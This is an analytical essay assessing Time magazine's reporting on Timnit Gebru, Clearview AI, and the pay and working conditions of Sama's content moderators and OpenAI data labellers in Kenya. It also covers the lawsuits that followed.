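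Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after leaving Google. It started with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and other donors. One of its first projects used satellite images to study the legacy of apartheid in South African townships. Gebru told Fortune (2022) that she had expected large technology companies to blacklist her, and that she wanted DAIR's researchers spread across different places because people in some places have no influence over what technology companies do. Foundation funding means DAIR depends on donors rather than on those companies. Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru* describes her as DAIR's executive director, with a memoir and manifesto forthcoming.

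Perrigo also quotes an unpublished article that Gebru wrote after a conference in 2015. She wrote that what worried her about the future of AI was that such a "homogeneous" set of men was developing it, and not that machines might seize control. Simonite quotes a similar Facebook post from the following year. Gebru and her co-authors kept to this view in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They replied that the imagined future risks in the letter distracted from harm that companies were already doing. Neither the profile nor the reply shows that the risk of losing control of AI is small. Somebody can worry about both that risk and present harm, and rules on what companies may build would affect both.

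The profile is least reliable on Gebru's earlier research. Perrigo writes that *Gender Shades* found IBM's and Microsoft's systems "almost perfect at detecting images of white people". The systems were guessing gender, and IBM's was far from perfect on lighter-skinned women. He also writes that the data set used to train the software had very few Black women, but Buolamwini and Gebru did not examine the companies' training data. They found a shortage of darker-skinned women in public test sets. Perrigo retells ProPublica's findings on COMPAS without mentioning that the vendor disputed them, which Simonite does mention.

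### A tribute to Gebru and an entry for Clearview

In May 2022 Time named Gebru one of the year's 100 most influential people. The magazine invites admirers or colleagues to write many of these entries, and Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, contributed Gebru's. Noble (2022) wrote in *Timnit Gebru* that Google "ultimately fired" her after she co-authored a paper that "exposed racial discrimination and environmental harm" in the company's AI systems. Four months earlier, Time had reported the firing as disputed.

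Noble's word may well be more accurate, as the emails suggest, but her tribute gives no evidence for it. She also overstates what the paper did. It reviewed other people's findings about language models in general and did not investigate Google's products. Noble was hardly neutral, since the paper cites her book. None of this is improper in a tribute. The tribute is good evidence that a leading scholar in the field admired Gebru and that Time's editors considered her influential, but it does little to settle anything that Google contests.

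Time's 2023 list of influential people in AI went back to giving both versions of Gebru's departure from Google. But Time's *Timnit Gebru* (2023) says she lost her job after refusing to remove her name from the paper, and omits her offer to remove it under certain conditions.

A year before Noble's tribute, Time had put Clearview AI on its first list of influential companies. Time praised the company's "innovative facial-recognition tools", which searched more than three billion images, and said thousands of American police departments used them. It credited the company with helping to identify people who had stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. It also reported that civil rights advocates feared abuses, that some groups and governments wanted a ban, and that a Canadian official had compared the tools' use to "mass surveillance". The entry ended with a statement from Clearview's chief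 executive, Hoan Ton-That, that the company was working with police to balance privacy and security.

Freddy Martinez, a policy analyst at the campaign group Open The Government, attacked the choice in the Techdirt article *Time Magazine Lauds Clearview AI Despite Its Sketchy Facial Recognition Tech*. He wrote that Clearview had taken people's pictures from social media without permission, and that by celebrating it Time was "complicit in the degradation of our privacy". He also said the claim about the Capitol lacked evidence. The entry cites none, but the New York Times had reported in January 2021 that police in Miami were using Clearview to look for rioters.

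Time's criteria for the list included leadership and success as well as influence, and Martinez quotes the magazine as saying that the companies on it "are helping to chart an essential path forward". This weakens the usual defence of Clearview's inclusion, which is that a company can be influential without being virtuous. Clearview had certainly changed police work, and Time had recognised influence without virtue before, when it made Adolf Hitler its Man of the Year for 1938.

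In February 2021, two months before the list, Canada's privacy commissioner, Daniel Therrien, said that what Clearview did "is mass surveillance and it is illegal". Time's caveat was also weaker than the facts already available, because it mentioned mass surveillance but not his conclusion that it was illegal.

Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have reached similar conclusions and together fined Clearview more than €90 million since 2022 for collecting Europeans' faces without a legal basis. Clearview says it has no business in the European Union and isn't subject to its rules. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine in 2024, it said that earlier penalties had not changed the company's behaviour and that it was looking into holding the directors personally liable.

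In the United States, Clearview settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union in May 2022. It agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide and, for five years, to anyone in Illinois, including the police. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a separate settlement for people whose faces were in the database. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the settlement gave them a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. In Britain, a tribunal cancelled a £7.5 million fine against Clearview in 2023. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British data protection law does cover Clearview and sent the rest of the company's appeal back to the lower one. The case was still going at the end of that year.

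## Documents and workers' accounts: Billy Perrigo's investigations

Billy Perrigo, who wrote Time's profile of Gebru, had covered content moderation before he reported on Kenya. In his 2021 article "I Sold My Soul", he wrote about moderators for WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging service, who alleged pay discrimination. *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, published on 14 February 2022, described the Nairobi office where Sama, a California outsourcing company, had moderated Facebook for all of sub-Saharan Africa since 2019.

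Perrigo said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) that he was "by no means the first to report" that social media companies depend on people for this work. He added evidence from inside one Sama office. Sama's website did not mention the office's work for Facebook. He interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees, most of them anonymously, and read hundreds of pages of company emails, payslips and contracts.

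### The charges and the replies

| Finding | Perrigo's evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyans took home about $1.46 an hour and foreign staff about $2.20 | Payslips | Sama: it paid three times the Kenyan minimum wage |
| The working week could be as long as 45 hours | A 2019 contract | Sama: it capped the week at 37 hours |
| Moderators had to average about 50 seconds an item and be right 84% of the time | Performance reviews and interviews | Sama: no answer. Meta: it asked contractors to let moderators take the time they needed |
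| Recruits did not know what the job involved | Interviews | Sama: it had since become more open with new staff |
| Managers refused breaks that counsellors had requested | Interviews, one with a former counsellor | Sama: it had improved its mental health support after 2019 |
| Sama fired Daniel Motaung while he was organising a union | The dismissal letter and interviews | Sama: it had dismissed three people who broke workplace rules |

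Sama's reply on wages doesn't contradict the payslips. Kenya has no single minimum wage. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) put the minimum for a Nairobi receptionist at $1.52 an hour, slightly more than a Kenyan moderator took home, although the moderator's figure is after tax. Sama probably had a lower-paid occupation in mind. A study by three MIT researchers had found that Sama's average pay, including benefits, was about 2.5 times the minimum wage.

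The main disagreement is over what to compare the wages with. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, had argued in 2018 that paying much more would distort the local labour market. The moderators compared themselves with people doing the same work in other countries. Facebook had reason to know that the work could cause lasting harm, because in 2020 it had agreed to pay $52 million towards mental health treatment for some of its American moderators. Even a decent wage by Nairobi standards can be poor compensation for that risk.

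The disputed hours change the hourly pay figures only modestly. If Kenyan moderators worked 37 hours rather than 45 for the same money, they took home about $1.78 an hour.

The speed target for moderators is hard to reconcile with Facebook's public statements. In 2018 a Facebook vice-president, Ellen Silver, wrote that reviewers did not have to evaluate "any set number of posts". But employees said they spent around eight hours a day logged into Facebook's moderation software. At the target of 50 seconds an item, a moderator would get through 576 items in that time, which Perrigo rounded to "nearly 580". The target could vary from 36 to 70 seconds, equivalent to between 800 and about 410 items a day.

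Her statement could be literally true, because the figure of 576 follows from the target and nobody gave it to the moderators. A moderator whom Perrigo calls Idris also said that the pressure came from Sama's managers, who worried about what Facebook would think. The performance reviews show that Sama measured people against targets, but not that Facebook chose the numbers.

The 84% accuracy target was less strict than it sounds. A moderator's decision counted as right if a more senior analyst agreed with both the decision and the reason for it. A moderator who handled 576 items could have about 92 decisions marked wrong and still meet the target.

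Perrigo also saw Facebook guidelines that told moderators to approve a video after 15 seconds if its title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked innocent and nobody had flagged a particular moment in it. He suggested that this might explain why videos inciting violence stayed up in Ethiopia during its civil war, and gave the example of a two-hour video in Amharic that remained online for at least three months after a rights group reported it. The explanation is plausible, but if the group pointed to particular moments in the video, the 15-second rule didn't apply and the delay must have had another cause, such as a shortage of Amharic speakers.

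Facebook's part in that war is now the subject of a separate lawsuit in Kenya. The petitioners allege that its algorithms amplified hateful posts, and the case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026).

### Motaung's dismissal

Daniel Motaung was a 27-year-old South African graduate when he answered an advertisement for Zulu speakers in early 2019. He says Sama did not tell him what he would be watching until he had moved to Kenya and signed a non-disclosure agreement. That July he and his colleagues started a WhatsApp group, which soon had more than 100 members. He drafted a petition that asked Sama to double everyone's pay and threatened a strike if management did not "substantively engage" within seven days. Motaung reasoned that Sama could replace any one worker but not all of them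 at once, and that its contract with Facebook allowed no interruptions.

The group presented the petition on 30 July. Within days two executives flew in from San Francisco and Sama suspended Motaung. Three participants told Perrigo that one of the executives, Cindy Abramson, made them choose between the group and their jobs. Abramson declined to comment, and Sama said its leaders had come to hear employees' concerns. The group gave in before the seven days were up.

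On 20 August Sama fired Motaung for acts that "could amount to bullying, harassment and coercion" and that had put its relationship with Facebook "at great risk". He then lost his work permit and had three weeks to leave the country.

Perrigo read both the petition and the dismissal letter, so the strike threat and Sama's stated reasons for firing Motaung are not in doubt. There is only testimony on whether Motaung bullied anyone. Sama told him that colleagues had accused him of forcing them to sign the petition. He calls the idea ridiculous and suspects the company of pressing them to make statements. The dispute matters because Kenyan law protects employees from dismissal over union membership, including planned membership.

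Sama's other defence was that there had never been "a strike or labor action". Foxglove replied in *Sama's response to TIME's exposé on Facebook moderators* (2022) that Time had reported only a threat to strike. Foxglove, a legal nonprofit in London, is not neutral because it supports Motaung's case, but it is mostly right. Perrigo once called Motaung "the leader of the failed 2019 strike", which was careless. But more than 100 people setting their employer a strike deadline is surely labour action in the ordinary sense.

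Time corrected two passages the day after publication. It had said that many employees returned to the office without being able to get a COVID-19 vaccine, but Sama had offered vaccines. It had also misdescribed a charge for home-office furniture, which applied only to staff who wanted something other than a basic $30 option. Neither mistake affects the findings on pay, targets or Motaung.

On the same occasion, Meta rejected the charge that it exported trauma to developing countries. It said it had more than 20 moderation sites, including some in Germany, Spain, Ireland and the United States, and needed reviewers who knew local languages and politics. The need for local knowledge is a good reason to hire Africans to review African posts, but it doesn't explain how much they were paid.

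### What the article changed

On 1 March 2022 Sama told its moderators that their pay would rise by 30% to 50%. The lowest-paid would take home about $2.20 an hour, as much as foreign staff had been earning, and everyone would get a yearly bonus of one month's salary. Perrigo noted that the announcement came two weeks after his investigation, but he did not claim that his investigation had caused the raise. Publicity is the most likely explanation, but moderators had also been leaving, including six Ethiopians in a single week in January, and Sama described the bonus as an incentive to stay.

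Motaung sued Sama and Meta on 10 May. Perrigo himself reported that, before his article came out, Foxglove had told Sama it was preparing legal action. The article brought the dispute to public attention but did not start the case, although Columbia Journalism Review credited it with leading to the lawsuit.

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would give up its $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook and cut about 200 jobs. It said it wanted to focus on labelling images, and it cited the economic climate in a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya: Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama*. Meta said it respected Sama's decision, according to Context's *Meta's main content moderation partner exits in E. Africa*. Bad publicity and the lawsuit may have contributed, though neither company said so.

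### The Kenyan cases

Motaung accuses Meta and Sama of forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting. He wants compensation for current and former staff, and wants outsourced moderators to get the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own employees, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*. Sama calls the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing". Meta says it never employed him.

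A second case followed in March 2023, when 183 moderators who were losing their jobs sued for unfair dismissal. They alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire people from Sama. Toussaint Nothias, a scholar at New York University who reviewed the cases in 2026, writes that Meta argued each time that Kenyan courts had no power over it. The judges disagreed, and one ruled that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in its software. Mediation failed in 2023, and Meta lost its appeals in September 2024.

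Three months later the *Guardian* reported that a Nairobi psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the former moderators. The diagnoses are stronger evidence of harm than a dozen interviews. But all the moderators diagnosed were suing, and without a comparison group the diagnoses can't show how much of the illness the work caused.

Sama complained about the lawsuits to Kenya's president, William Ruto, according to *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026). In December 2024 Ruto announced that a new law would stop people from suing outsourcing companies. Perrigo read the bill and found that it would instead protect those companies' clients, such as Meta, and leave the local contractors liable (*Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits*, 2024). The bill's sponsor argued that it would bring jobs to unemployed young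 people. Meta said it had not lobbied for the change. Tech workers have since challenged the clause in court, according to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*.

More than four years after Motaung sued, the two moderators' cases, now joined, have not reached a full hearing, and no court has decided whether his allegations are true. In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, and several witnesses for Sama to face cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The court also refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that a Kenyan campaign group, The Oversight Lab, was still calling for compensation in November.

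Sama has meanwhile lost more of Meta's business. In April 2026 it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said only that clients' programmes change, though supporters of the bill could cite the layoffs as a consequence of suing foreign companies.

### Labelling text for OpenAI

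The 2022 article was about AI only indirectly, because the workers it described moderated Facebook content rather than labelling data to train a model. While following it up, Perrigo learned that OpenAI had also been a client of Sama. He published that story on 18 January 2023, seven weeks after the release of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-3, was trained on hundreds of billions of words of web text and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. People could not clean that much text by hand, so OpenAI built a separate program to detect such material. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, and its workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

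Labels like these usually train a filter as follows. The program reads a passage and estimates the probability p that it belongs to a category, say hate speech. The worker's label y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the program's error is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the worker has marked a passage as hate speech, the loss is about 1.6 when the program gives it a probability of 0.2, and about 0.1 when the program gives it 0.9. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers to minimize the total loss over many passages. The program can then score text that no worker has read, and the company blocks whatever scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold blocks more abuse but also more harmless text, such as advice for people who have suffered abuse.

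OpenAI confirmed that the Sama workers had contributed to a detector that it eventually built into ChatGPT, and had also helped it remove toxic text from training data. The workers' judgement limits how accurate the detector can be. One labeller asked OpenAI how to classify a story that began with a rape and later became ambiguous about consent, and Perrigo found no answer in the documents.

For this story he interviewed four Sama employees, again anonymously, and read internal documents from both companies. OpenAI had signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The roughly three dozen workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama replied that they could earn between $1.46 and $3.74, and that the $12.50 also covered its buildings, benefits and supervisors. Sama gave no breakdown of these costs, so its profit can't be worked out from these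 figures.

The claims about workload rest on testimony and are more seriously disputed. Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. A worker labelling 250 would have about two minutes for each passage, which could exceed 1,000 words, and a worker labelling 70 would have nearly eight minutes. All four employees said the work had left them with mental scars and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

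Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It said the reason was a second project, in which it collected images for OpenAI. It had delivered 1,400 images, some labelled with OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the project began. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images, that there had been a miscommunication, and that it had not opened the files.

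The four employees told Perrigo that their managers had given them another reason, his Facebook article. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues, "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." This is the best evidence that Time's reporting changed what Sama did, although the trouble over the images arose in the same month and may have been enough by itself to end the work. The airline group Lufthansa also confirmed that, after the article, a subsidiary had its name removed from Sama's website and then stopped doing business with Sama.

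Because of the cancellation, most of the workers moved to other projects without the $70 monthly bonus for explicit material, and some lost their jobs. One said they had told management that the work "was a way to provide for our families".

### Data workers since then

More recent research has found similar conditions beyond Sama. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), the labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and recorded more than 60 cases of serious harm to mental health. Low pay is a problem in rich countries too. In a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the Communications Workers of America, a union, median pay was $15 an hour and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Neither study used a random sample, so these figures can't be generalised to the whole industry.

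Workers often can't tell whom they are ultimately working for. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss nonprofit PersonalData.io traced chains of subcontractors to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, in research summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If the Kenyan courts hold Meta responsible for Sama's moderators, those clients will have a reason to find out how their contractors treat workers.
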